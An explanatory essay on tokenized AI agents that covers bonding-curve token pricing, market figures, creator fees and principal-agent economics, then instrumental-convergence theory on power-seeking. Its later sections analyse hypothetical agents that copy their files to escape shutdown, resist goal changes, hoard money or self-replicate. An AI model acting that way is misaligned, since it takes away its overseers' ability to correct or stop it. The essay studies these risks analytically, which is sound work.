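# When an AI agent's financial stake depends on its own popularity

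## Who profits when an AI agent becomes popular

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and accounts so that it can act over time as well as answer questions. Some agents run social media accounts, and since late 2024 thousands of them have also had an associated crypto token, which is a tradable unit on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Agents with a token are usually called tokenized agents. If an agent becomes better known, more people may buy its token, which benefits anyone who already holds it.

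The worry is that money earned from an agent's popularity might change how the agent behaves. The agent might start to advertise itself, and perhaps go on to gather funds, reach and protection from being switched off. Whether that happens depends on who receives the money and how, if at all, it could influence the agent.

### The parts of a tokenized agent

An AI agent's language model usually comes from another company. Sherwood News' *“AI agent” crypto tokens rise* lists Grok, Gemini and Llama as common choices and adds that several projects do not reveal which model they use. A standing prompt, which the model reads before it acts, gives the agent a name, a personality and orders. Memory stores earlier posts, replies and results, and software feeds some of this back to the model. Tools let the agent post on X, look up prices or send a payment, and a wallet holds its crypto.

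Developers who spoke to Sherwood News thought that agents differ mostly in the personality and tools that people add, and much less in the underlying model. A deployer, the person or company that sets up the agent, can rewrite the personality and tools in an afternoon.

An agent's token is an entry on a blockchain, separate from the agent's software, which does not have to refer to it. A stranger can launch one, which is how Truth Terminal, the first famous case, got its best-known token.

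The Block's *What are AI agent tokens?* (2026) says that a token can give its buyer access to the agent's services, a share of its revenue and votes on its development, but that many agent tokens trade on hype and attention alone. Those tokens are memecoins, which carry no claim on earnings and whose price depends on attention and the hope of resale.

### How a launch site creates and prices a token

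Anyone can create a token on Pump.fun, a site on the Solana blockchain, for a few dollars at most. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, describe the procedure as it worked in September 2025. The site creates 1 billion units, reserves 206.9 million for later and offers the other 793.1 million through a bonding curve, a formula that sets the price according to how much people have already bought. The program tracks an amount x of SOL, Solana's own currency, and an amount y of tokens, and keeps their product fixed:

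x × y = k, with price = x / y

At launch x is 30 SOL and y is 1.073 billion tokens. The 30 SOL are fictitious, a bookkeeping entry that gives the first buyer a price above zero, and so are about 280 million of the tokens. Every purchase raises the price by adding to x and subtracting from y, and every sale does the reverse.

Suppose the first buyer spends 10 SOL. The site deducts a 1.25% fee, so 9.875 SOL enter the formula, x becomes 39.875, and y falls to about 807 million. The buyer receives the difference, roughly 266 million tokens, more than a quarter of all the tokens that will ever exist. This single purchase raises the price by 77%.

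Once traders have put in 85 real SOL, the token "graduates", which means the site moves that SOL and the reserved tokens into an ordinary trading pool. By then the price is almost 15 times what it was at launch, and the market capitalization (price times number of tokens) is about $69,000. The first buyer's tokens are now worth 109 SOL on paper, but selling them all at once into a pool that contains only 85 SOL would bring in about 48 SOL before fees. The whole supply is worth about 411 SOL on paper, nearly five times what is in the pool. The much larger market capitalizations in headlines about rich AI agents can also overstate what holders could get by selling, since they too multiply the latest price by every token in existence.

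The formula doesn't measure how good the agent is. Marino and colleagues compare the market to Keynes's "beauty contest", in which each player tries to guess what the other players will pick. Of the 655,770 tokens created that month, only 4,338 graduated, about one in 150. The best predictor of graduation was money arriving quickly in a small number of trades. The study also documents creators who inflate the price of their own token and sell their holdings before it graduates. A creator doing this needs only one burst of attention, so the agent doesn't have to last.

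Pump.fun has since changed its terms to let creators price new tokens in other assets, including tokenized shares, according to The Defiant's *Pump.fun Lets Creators Launch Coins Priced In Tokenized Stocks*.

Virtuals Protocol, the main launch site built specifically for agents, ties the token more closely to what the agent can do. Sherwood News, citing the data firm CoinMarketCap, reported in early 2025 that an agent whose value reached $503,000 got its own trading pool and "becomes autonomous on Twitter". By then, Virtuals had helped launch over 14,000 agents in under three months. The total was over 17,000 in September 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of agents that trade and invest, so launches had slowed considerably.

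### The size of the market

Estimates of the AI agent sector's peak market cap differ by billions of dollars because data firms disagree about which tokens belong in the category. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout*, which uses the tracker Cookie.fun, puts the peak at about $20 billion on January 6, 2025, before a quick drop to $11.3 billion. Sherwood News, using data from CoinGecko, puts it at $15.7 billion.

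The latest dated figure for the total market value of AI agent tokens is $3.2 billion on August 18, 2026, from Webull's *An AI Agent Token Once Worth $2.4 Billion*. An undated Danish-language CoinGecko page, *Førende AI Agents-coins efter markedsværdi*, lists $3.12 billion across 659 tokens. The fairest comparison uses a single source, and by CoinGecko's figures the market has lost about 80% of its peak value. Some tokens did far worse. The ai16z project, later renamed ElizaOS, was once worth $2.4 billion, but on August 4, 2026, its founder told investors to sell and declared the token dead.

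Even $3 billion is far more than the amount that depends on the popularity of particular agents. CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap* defines an agent loosely, as a program that can act on its own to achieve goals, and the category includes companies that sell services to agents and their builders. Four of these (Venice, Virtuals, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and Kite) make up 63% of the total in the Danish listing. Tokens that belong to a single agent are much smaller. The token of Aixbt, an agent that analyzes markets, has a market cap of $22 million, compared with $20 million for Freysa's and $2 million for Botto's.

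A wider survey, *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), covers 979 tokens that combine AI and blockchains, worth $16.03 billion in total, and finds that the top tenth of them account for 91.1% of the value. If agent tokens follow the same pattern, large sums depend on the popularity of a few agents, and very little depends on the popularity of the rest.

### What it means for an agent to own a wallet

News stories often describe an agent as a millionaire. On a blockchain, that can only mean that somebody or something controls the account's key. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0* that an ordinary account on Ethereum, another large blockchain, is controlled by a single private key, a secret number used to sign each transaction. The network checks the signature but cannot check whether a language model or a person decided to sign.

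Several arrangements go by the same name. The deployer may keep the signing key and approve each payment the agent proposes, so the agent effectively owns nothing. Or the agent's software may sign payments by itself while running on the deployer's server, where the deployer can copy the key or shut the agent down. A stricter design creates the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Newer account types can add spending limits and permissions that expire.

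Outsiders can rarely tell which arrangement they are looking at. Public wallets show which transactions went through, but *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* points out that nobody outside can audit how a particular agent is configured. The Block notes suspicions that people secretly run some of the successful agents, and Webull describes a proposed class action alleging that human insiders ran ai16z's supposedly autonomous fund. So when a wallet sells tokens after a popular post, the ledger shows the sale but not who decided to make it.

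### Four ways to have a stake in popularity

A popularity stake is any arrangement in which someone's money, or the agent's continued operation, depends on how much attention the agent gets. Four kinds are common, and they differ in who gets paid and for what.

The simplest way to profit from an agent's popularity is to hold its token. Deployers, traders and a wallet in the agent's name can all hold it, and their holdings gain value on paper when the price rises. Collecting that gain requires selling, which pushes the price down for everyone else. Holders can also promote the agent themselves, whether or not it ever mentions its token. Sherwood News observed that attaching memecoins to agents gave traders a financial reason to push the agents out into the world.

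Creator fees, by contrast, depend on trading volume, not price. In September 2025, Pump.fun charged 1.25% of the value of each trade, of which 0.3% went to whoever launched the token and 0.95% to the platform. A million dollars of trading paid the token's creator $3,000 whether people were buying or selling, so a scandal can earn the creator as much as a success. The creator may have no connection with the agent, since strangers can launch tokens too. The platform gains even more from trading than the creator does. Blockworks' *Pump.fun* says that the platform charges nothing to create a token, so it earns money from new launches only when people trade.

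An agent can also benefit from popularity by earning enough to keep running. If it sells a service or collects fees, it can pay for its own models and servers. The money goes to the companies that supply the computing and the agent keeps operating, so this stake can exist even if no person makes a profit. In practice, people usually decide where the income goes. In March 2026, Pump.fun introduced Tokenized Agents, a feature that spends part of an agent's revenue on buying and destroying its tokens to reduce the supply. According to The Defiant's *Pumpfun Launches Automated Buyback Tool for AI Agent Tokens*, the token's creator chooses the percentage, can change it at any time and may claim the remainder. An agent could therefore earn well and still shut down because its creator kept the money instead of paying for servers.

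Some tokens also let holders vote on the agent's design. These votes don't pay holders directly, but they give people who profit from a higher price a say in what the agent does next. Holders could vote for a louder personality or for more posts about the token. According to Webull's article, buyers of agent tokens rarely received any rights, so for most agents voting rights have been mainly a marketing claim.

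### Four routes from money to behavior

None of these payments changes an agent by itself. A price increase affects a language model only if it changes the model's input text, its weights or its chances of being kept. This could happen in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

Instruction is the most direct explanation. The prompt or the memory mentions the token, and the model acts on what it reads. This can happen even if the deployer never ordered any promotion, because an agent that reads replies to its own posts receives token holders' questions about the price along with its instructions. Running the same model with and without the lines about the token, and counting the promotional posts each time, would test this. If instruction is the whole explanation, the promotion stops when those lines are removed.

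Someone can also train the model on its popularity, updating its weights (the numbers that determine its output) with likes, followers or the token price as the score. A habit of self-promotion learned this way should persist even after every mention of the token is removed. To show this, a researcher would compare the model's responses to identical prompts before and after training, ideally alongside a copy trained on a score unrelated to popularity. Many deployers only rent access to a model another company trained, and they can change its prompt far more easily than its weights. A claim that the market has trained an agent to promote itself therefore needs proof that training took place.

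With operator adjustment, the people running an agent do the learning. They watch the numbers and rewrite an agent that doesn't make money. A dated history of prompts and settings would be strong evidence of this if edits clustered after price drops and the agent's behavior changed with each edit but stayed steady in between. Deployers seldom publish such histories. There is a hint that the people behind an agent matter a great deal, though, because the Virtuals team told the interviewers for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that successful agents tended to have founders who identified themselves publicly and knew trading.

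Self-promotion can become more common through survival alone, without any individual agent changing. Deployers shut down agents that earn nothing and copy those that do well, so over time the population fills with agents like the ones that earned money. The Spore.fun experiment deliberately built in this process by letting agents reproduce if their token rose. Showing that it happens elsewhere requires records of a whole population, including the agents that failed. Those records must show that self-promoters became more common while each agent's behavior stayed the same, and that copies resembled their originals. A sample of famous agents is not enough, because self-promoters are easier to notice and would dominate it even if no deployer had ever shut down a quiet agent. A token's collapse also doesn't show that its agent was shut down. Pump.fun does not host the agents, so an agent can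 keep posting after its token collapses as long as somebody pays to run it.

A single post that praises a token fits all four routes. It also fits a fifth possibility, that a person typed it.

### Self-promotion, influence and power-seeking

Writers on this subject often let fame, influence and power run together, and for tokenized agents that hides most of what is in dispute.

Self-promotion is behavior aimed at drawing attention to the agent or its token, whether or not it succeeds. An agent that posts its token's name every hour to an account with no readers is promoting itself, even though it changes nobody's mind and acquires nothing.

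An agent has influence when it changes what others believe or do, whether or not it meant to. For example, an agent that publishes shipping data under a company's name and never refers to itself has influence if traders act on its figures. It gains that influence without promoting itself or taking anything beyond what its job requires.

Power-seeking means gaining resources, reach, or protection from being shut down or changed, beyond what the assigned task needs. An agent can do this without promoting itself or persuading anyone. For example, an agent assigned to summarize the news seeks power if it copies its own files and passwords to a second server so that its deployer can no longer turn it off.

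The clause about the assigned task matters most where money is involved. An agent ordered to raise funds is doing its job when it raises them, even if the job is uncomfortable, and the ambition belongs to whoever wrote the orders. That reasoning doesn't cover an agent that keeps collecting after it reaches its target or hides some of the money from its deployer. A large balance isn't evidence that an agent sought the money, because strangers can send tokens to any public wallet address, and an agent can become rich on paper without doing anything.

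## Economic theory: what pay tied to attention rewards

An agent's deployer has limited time to divide between making the agent better at its job and making it better known, and a popularity stake may pay far more for the second. Economists studied this kind of choice long before AI agents existed, using teachers, builders and restaurant managers as examples.

### Paying for one task out of two

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work that the principal can't fully observe. Shareholders have this problem with chief executives, and homeowners with builders. "Agent" here doesn't refer to AI, so "worker" is a less confusing name for the hired party.

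The usual remedy is to pay for results, for example with a commission on sales. That works less well if the job has several parts and the results reflect only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the tests covered. One teacher in South Carolina had already given her students test answers to improve her own rating.

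In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the principal can measure (t₁) and one that nobody can measure (t₂). The worker's pay is

pay = αx + β, with x = t₁ + luck

where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance x. Effort has a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. An extra hour therefore costs the worker the same wherever it goes, but it earns α on the first task and nothing on the second. With any bonus at all, however small, the worker drops the second task.

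A fixed wage can work better than bonuses when only part of a job is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and that within those hours they will divide their time however the principal asks. In their example, a builder's punctuality is easy to measure but attention to detail isn't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

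The result softens when the two tasks compete less directly for the worker's time. For a worker indifferent to risk, the best bonus on the measured task becomes

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which a little more work on the first task raises the cost of doing more of the second, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If doing more of one task makes the other harder, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus shrinks and can become a penalty. If doing more of one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

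Publicity is the part of an AI agent deployer's work that the market measures. Followers and trades are visible within minutes, but hardly any outsiders can tell whether a change to the agent's memory made it more accurate. Publicity could still help improve the agent if it brings in users who report faults, rather than people who only trade its token.

The deployer's case is worse than the builder's because nobody can lower the bonus when the agent's work starts to suffer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal picks the bonus, knows that it distorts the work, and can forbid competing activities instead of paying for the right ones. A deployer's pay, by contrast, comes from a market price and a fee that a launch site has set for everybody.

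### An hour of improvement against an hour of publicity

Suppose a deployer holds 10% of an agent's tokens. An hour of improvement adds $20,000 to what the tokens are worth in the long run, but buyers are slow to notice, and only half of that shows up in the price within a week. An hour of publicity adds $60,000 within the week, all of which vanishes before the year is out. The numbers are invented, and they ignore the way a large sale pushes the price down. The deployer's share comes to this:

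| | Sell after a week | Sell after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of improvement | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| One hour of publicity | $6,000 | $0 |

An hour spent on publicity earns a deployer six times as much as an hour spent on improvement if they sell next week, but nothing if they sell in a year. Most deployers probably don't know when they will sell, so suppose they sell next week with probability p and in a year otherwise. The hour then earns an average of 2,000 − 1,000p dollars if spent on improvement and 6,000p dollars if spent on publicity. The two are equal when p is 2/7, so publicity earns more on average if the chance of selling next week is at least 29%.

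Giving the deployer a bigger stake doesn't help. At 50% of the tokens, the figures for an early sale are $5,000 and $30,000, which is the same ratio. In this example the incentive depends on how long the deployer keeps the tokens, whereas people who praise founders for having "skin in the game" usually mean the size of the holding.

For improvement to pay an early seller more than publicity does, buyers would have to notice improvements faster and also stop overpaying for publicity. Even if the full $20,000 reached the price within a week, the early seller would make $2,000 from improvement, a third of what publicity pays. The deployer's $6,000 from publicity comes from buyers who overpay during the good week, then take the loss when they hold on for the year.

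### Fees that pay for trading in either direction

A creator fee rewards trading whether the token's price rises or falls. Bags, a site for launching tokens on Solana, pays developers 1% of all trading in tokens linked to their work, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

If an agent posts something outrageous, holders may rush to sell while bargain hunters buy. Suppose the token's market cap falls from $2 million to $1.2 million that day on $5 million of trading. A deployer who collects a 1% fee on trades and owns no tokens would still make $50,000. A quiet week with $200,000 of trading would pay the deployer $2,000, no matter how much the agent improved.

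Owning tokens restrains this deployer somewhat. With 10% of the supply, the deployer loses $80,000 on paper from the same scandal and ends up $30,000 worse off after counting fee income. Because the fee is 1% of trading volume and the loss is 10% of the fall in market cap, the deployer profits only if trading volume exceeds ten times that fall. A deployer who has already sold down to 1% profits as soon as trading volume exceeds the fall, and here it is several times larger.

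An episode from January 2026 shows what this looks like for the person being paid. Steve Yegge, a veteran software engineer, had released Gas Town, a free program for coordinating several coding agents. Gas Town is not itself a tokenized agent, but the incentives were much the same. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke's reconstruction, a crypto trader created a token called GAS on Bags and directed part of the trading fees to Yegge, and then that trader or others wrote to Yegge about these "earnings".

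Yegge endorsed the token in a post on January 15, and its market cap reached about $60 million. Two days later he said he would spend less time on crypto Twitter and more on building Gas Town. GAS lost over half its value within 24 hours, according to SolanaFloor's *Solana AI Meta Collapses as Developers Distance Themselves From Memecoins*. He then wrote in a longer post that the token gave holders no ownership of his work, and the market cap dropped to about $1.2 million. Yegge put his income from the fees at "just shy of $300k", as quoted in The Defiant's *GAS Tanks 90% After AI Dev ‘Steps Back’*. If he received the full 1%, that implies nearly $30 million of trading.

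Yegge's promise to give the product more attention did not noticeably support the token's price, but this does not show that traders punished him for choosing to improve the product. They had seen many developers disappear, and many read his first post as a sign that he was leaving. Other tokens on Bags were also falling. RALPH, named after another developer's coding technique, fell from nearly $50 million to $12 million within days.

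Pump.fun co-founder Alon Cohen said in January 2026 that the site would change its creator fees because they encouraged people to create tokens, which carries little risk, more than to trade them. ForkLog reported that he considered this dangerous. Pump.fun makes its money from trading, so Cohen isn't a neutral critic, but his complaint fits the theory fairly well. A share of future trading gives a creator a small chance of a large payoff from a token that costs little to launch, and a creator who wants better odds can launch another token instead of looking after the last one.

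### Why token holders may want the hype

*Executive compensation and short-termist behaviour in speculative markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) explains why owners, in this case the token holders, might prefer this arrangement even though the deployer is neglecting what they own.

Their model concerns a stock market in which investors disagree about what a company is worth. A share is then worth more than the company's expected earnings, because its owner can sell it later to someone who is too optimistic. For example, suppose two groups of traders both think a token is worth $1 on average. News next week will lead one group to value it at $1.50 and the other at $0.50, but nobody knows yet which group will be which. Anyone who owns the token now can count on $1.50 next week, either by keeping it if they value it at that much or by selling it to the other group. Today's price can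 therefore reach $1.50, although nobody believes the token is worth more than $1 on average.

If the news will divide people more sharply, into those who value the token at $1.80 and those who value it at $0.20, the price can reach $1.80. Owners then gain from the disagreement alone, because the average opinion hasn't changed. So controversy can raise a token's price as well as its trading volume.

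This depends on the pessimists having no way to act on their opinion. In a stock market they can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later at what they hope is a lower price. On a launch site's bonding curve, people can sell only tokens they already own, so pessimists stay away and the optimists set the price.

Bolton and his co-authors show that, under these conditions, the best pay contract for the existing shareholders may reward a manager for raising the short-term share price at the expense of the company's long-run value. The manager does things that excite the optimists, and the shareholders sell to them. The shareholders wrote the contract, so nobody has deceived them.

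Some evidence suggests that real companies behave this way. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) examines the effects of a US regulation that removed limits on short selling. If the theory is right, making it easier for pessimists to bet against a stock should make hype less profitable, and companies should stop paying for it. Chief executives' pay did shift toward the longer term, and the shift was concentrated in companies whose investors disagreed most and whose institutional shareholders had short horizons. Longer-term pay was associated with longer-term investment and less manipulation of reported earnings.

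Those companies had boards that wrote contracts, but a tokenized agent seldom has anything like a board, so its holders have to find other ways to pay for promotion. In Goedecke's account of GAS, traders set up the payment without first asking the developer, Yegge, and then told him the money was waiting. The arrangement looks a lot like a speculative shareholder's ideal contract, except that Yegge could and did walk away from it.

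A prominent trader known as Ansem offered to handle the publicity for Yegge, writing "just code brotha we'll bullpost for you", according to SolanaFloor. The offer, which would have left the developer to build while traders advertised, resembles a remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom, who find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the rest. It might have worked if buyers had cared only about the software, but they seem to have also wanted the developer's public support.

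### The case that tokens align everyone's interests

Supporters of agent tokens start from the same facts but are much more hopeful. They argue that anyone who owns part of an agent wants it to succeed, whether that is its deployer, a user or another builder. A token can also raise money before an agent has any customers, and GAS did at least raise money. Yegge had built Gas Town without raising much and with only vague plans to earn any from it (DSHR's Blog, 2026), and he told the traders that their money would help the project succeed.

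*Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) develops the idea into a proposed social contract between people and AI. (The third author is an AI agent that collected material for the literature review.) AI agents would earn tokens for checking data accurately or managing a portfolio well, and people would earn them for supplying good data and feedback. Both would also receive credentials they can't transfer, called "soulbound" tokens, which would give them access to more valuable tasks and let them vote. Programs on a blockchain would make the payments automatically. Chaffer and his co-authors call the framework speculative and leave testing to future research.

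Much of this doesn't depend on the agent's popularity. An agent that earns tokens for checking data gets them even if nobody has heard of it, and a soulbound credential can't be sold. The problem is the tradable tokens. An agent may earn 100 of them through careful work, but whoever holds them gains as much if the price doubles as if the agent earned another 100 at the old price.

The scheme also needs somebody to measure the work. In the formal model of Xia and colleagues, an agent's reward depends on the transaction it submits and on the state of the blockchain before and after. A blockchain records payments, trades and votes. It doesn't record whether an agent's advice was good unless someone enters a verdict, and then that person's incentives matter too. Xia and colleagues call agents and blockchains "symbiotic", but they also think that builders lack the theory to reason about whether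 such incentives work and how they fail.

The second half of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper gives better support for the alignment argument. It compares workers who do and don't own the asset they work with, using fast-food chains as an example. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of the chain's own restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. High rewards for sales are safe with franchise owners because they bear the loss if they ruin the restaurant to boost this month's takings. A deployer who owns tokens should likewise bear a loss from ruining the agent.

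But the theory recommends ownership when the asset's value is fairly stable, other parts of the work are easy to measure, and the worker can tolerate risk. A token that loses 98% of its value within days fits these conditions poorly. Unlike a restaurant, a token can also be sold to a stranger within seconds, at a price that doesn't reflect the quality of the underlying work.

Tokens can do what their supporters hope only if the price follows the agent's usefulness. If a token carries no claim on earnings, its price may never rise when the agent improves, and then even holding it for ten years gives the deployer no reason to improve the agent. Buyers also have to be able to judge quality. If they discounted most publicity, so that an hour of it added $5,000 instead of $60,000, the deployer in the earlier example would get $500 from an hour of publicity and $1,000 from an hour of improvement,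 and would choose improvement even with a sale planned for next week.

Holders also have to keep their tokens, though this helps less than the table suggests. A deployer who must keep the tokens for a year gains nothing from publicity in the first week, but the same hour of publicity in week 51 earns $6,000 in week 52. A lock-up, which forbids sales before a certain date, may only move the hype to just before that date if buyers still can't judge quality.

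An agent that sells a service to customers and passes a fixed share of the revenue to token holders would come closest to meeting these conditions. GAS was far from meeting them. SolanaFloor argued that whenever a token gives holders no enforceable claim on a project's success, developers keep their freedom and holders bear the losses.

### Whose behavior the models predict

All of these models assume someone who wants money and changes their behavior to get it. Deployers, traders and launch sites fit that assumption well enough, but an AI agent may not, even if the wallet is in its name.

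Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue against simply relabeling the people in economic models as AI agents. Developers build AI systems to optimize, but can't be sure what a system is optimizing, because a training reward is like a contract that leaves many situations uncovered. The experimental evidence they cite is mixed. In some studies, language models made choices much like those of the rational consumers in textbooks, but other work disputes whether the models have stable preferences.

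The multitask model also fits AI workers poorly. In the model, publicity crowds out improvement because each extra hour of work is harder on the worker than the last. An AI agent can write 500 promotional posts overnight, for the price of some computing, without delaying any repairs. C₁₂ in the formula above would then be close to zero, and pay for attention would produce a great deal of publicity with little harm to the product. A feed full of self-promotion is therefore poor evidence that the deployer has neglected the agent. The model still applies to the deployer, whose own hours are limited.

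These models mostly leave out power-seeking. A deployer who plans to sell next week has little reason to care whether the agent is still running next month, let alone to protect it from shutdown. Creator fees give the deployer a somewhat stronger reason to keep an agent running, since they continue as long as people trade. In both cases the reason is the deployer's. The agent would need a goal of its own that money or continued operation served before it would gather money or resist shutdown on its own account.

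## Philosophical and formal theory: does a goal of popularity lead to seeking power?

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that an AI agent that plans well would collect resources and avoid shutdown whatever its goal, with few exceptions, because both would help it reach that goal. They call this instrumental convergence. If they are right, an agent whose only goal is popularity could end up seeking power without anyone telling it to.

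### The argument, premise by premise

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

The robot chooses whichever actions it predicts will win the most games. Faster software would win more games, so it has a reason to rewrite its own program. A rewrite that made it prefer checkers would lead to far fewer wins, so it protects its goal. It can't win games while it is off, so it tries to stop people from unplugging it. It also gathers computing power and energy because they help it win. Its goal includes no penalty for hurting people in the process.

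The argument also requires the robot's preferences to be consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for trips that bring it back to where it started. Omohundro expects that a system able to inspect itself will remove such flaws until it acts as if it were maximizing a single number, its utility. Even some defenders of the thesis doubt this step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an agent that maximizes utility but is skeptical of the argument that optimization has to produce such an agent.

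Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the chess robot into a general claim, which comes to roughly this:

1. The agent has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, that extends into the future.
2. It is good at predicting what its actions will lead to.
3. Certain means make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations.
4. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those means.

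Bostrom lists five such means: staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He adds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make an agent modest. But he allows that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks easy ways to get them or faces rivals of similar strength, as an AI agent on social media usually does.

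### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides a way of counting goals, which makes a claim about "a wide range of goals" easier to test.

They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The world is in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much discounted reward as possible.

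Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, draw a reward function at random, work out the most the agent could earn starting from s, and average over many draws:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can achieve starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step, since otherwise a long future would give every state a very high power value.

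The main results compare two branches an agent can take from the same state. If the first branch offers every option the second does, after relabeling the states, and possibly more, then it gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions. If the two branches are also properly separate, the first is at least as likely to be optimal.

"Most" here refers to a count of the ways to assign a set of rewards to states. For example, the rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned in six ways to three states where the agent could stay forever: shutdown, and two others that it can reach only by staying on. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of these assignments, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting rewards, the branch with fewer such states is never the better choice in more assignments than the larger branch.

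Shutdown leads to no other states, so it leaves an agent with about the fewest options possible. If arbitrary rewards replace the usual score in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal in the long run to avoid dying immediately.

Extrapolating from their proofs, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove this. They say they don't yet understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

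### A large following as a set of options

Suppose an AI agent has a small account and can bring about only one outcome, a newsletter with a few readers. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we can treat the value of each outcome to the agent as a random number, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The newsletter is then worth 0.5 on average. A large following would let the agent choose between keeping the newsletter, selling a product and raising money for a campaign. The agent would pick the one it values most, which is worth 0.75 on average because it is the highest of three draws.

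For k outcomes the average is k/(k+1). The chance that one draw falls below a number x is x, so the chance that all k of them do is xᵏ. The average of the best draw is then

∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1)

Turner and colleagues use the first two values in their example, where shutdown has a power of 1/2 and a state with two places to settle has a power of 2/3.

Extra options help most when the agent has few. Going from one to three adds 0.25, from three to ten adds about 0.16, and from ten to a hundred adds only about 0.08. The incentive to seek more therefore seems to shrink as options grow, though Bostrom points out that it may never quite reach zero. Even an agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to recheck the count, provided that using them had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

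Suppose that building a following uses up 0.2 of value, in effort or risk. Building it is still worthwhile on average, since the average gain is 0.25, but it is worthwhile for only about 47% of random goals. For the rest, the newsletter was already the best outcome or close to it, and large gains for a minority of goals raise the average. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a starker example, in which an action leading to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of goals, while an action leading to a power of 2/3 is optimal for two thirds. So even in the model, the more powerful position isn't always optimal for most goals.

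### When popularity is the goal itself

This counting is for reasoning about an agent whose goal is unknown. When the goal is popularity, we know much more, and we can predict self-promotion without a convergence argument. Advertising is about as close to such an agent's goal as moving pieces is to winning at chess. The task also requires gaining reach, so a million followers wouldn't be evidence of power-seeking.

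Instrumental convergence also predicts that the agent will hoard money, avoid shutdown and resist changes to its goal. How well these predictions hold up depends on the exact goal.

An agent that seeks popularity can use money to buy advertising and pay for servers. But if its goal is to get attention now, it should spend the money rather than save it. Saving makes sense only if future attention also counts, and if the agent either expects its money to buy more later or needs a reserve in case its income stops. An agent with no savings could therefore fit the theory as well as one with large savings.

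Whether an agent avoids shutdown also depends on its time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 1,000 followers a day, and that announcing its own permanent shutdown would bring in 50,000 sympathetic ones at once. If its goal is to have as many followers as possible in 30 days, it does better by shutting down, which gains 50,000 followers instead of 30,000. With a deadline a year away, it does better by staying on, which gains 365,000. Shutdown offers the chess robot no similar gain, because it can't win games after someone unplugs it.

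An agent with a popularity goal has a reason to resist if its deployer wants to replace that goal, for example by turning it into a quiet bookkeeping assistant. It has no such reason to defend its personality, and should drop any joke, opinion or name that readers dislike. Bostrom also allows for an agent to change its final goal when other people have preferences about that goal. If readers found an attention-seeking agent repellent and could see its real goal, the agent might gain followers by giving up that goal.

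It is harder to predict whether an agent that seeks popularity would copy itself. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that systems will try to protect themselves by making copies and spreading them. Copies on other platforms help an agent whose goal is the fame of a character, but if the goal concerns a single account, the copies compete with it for readers.

A popularity goal may also be defined by a number on a screen rather than by people's attention. Omohundro warns that a chess robot whose goal is to increase its internal win counter would stop playing chess and just increase the counter. Similarly, an agent that buys fake followers still has a use for money but no longer needs to please anybody.

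An open-ended goal also makes power-seeking harder to identify. An agent told to reach 100,000 followers can finish the job, but if it is told to become as popular as possible, more money will always help a little. Money can help without being necessary, though, and a deployer who asked for popularity didn't ask the agent to keep a secret wallet.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from premise 3 to premise 4, because an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. For example, more money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

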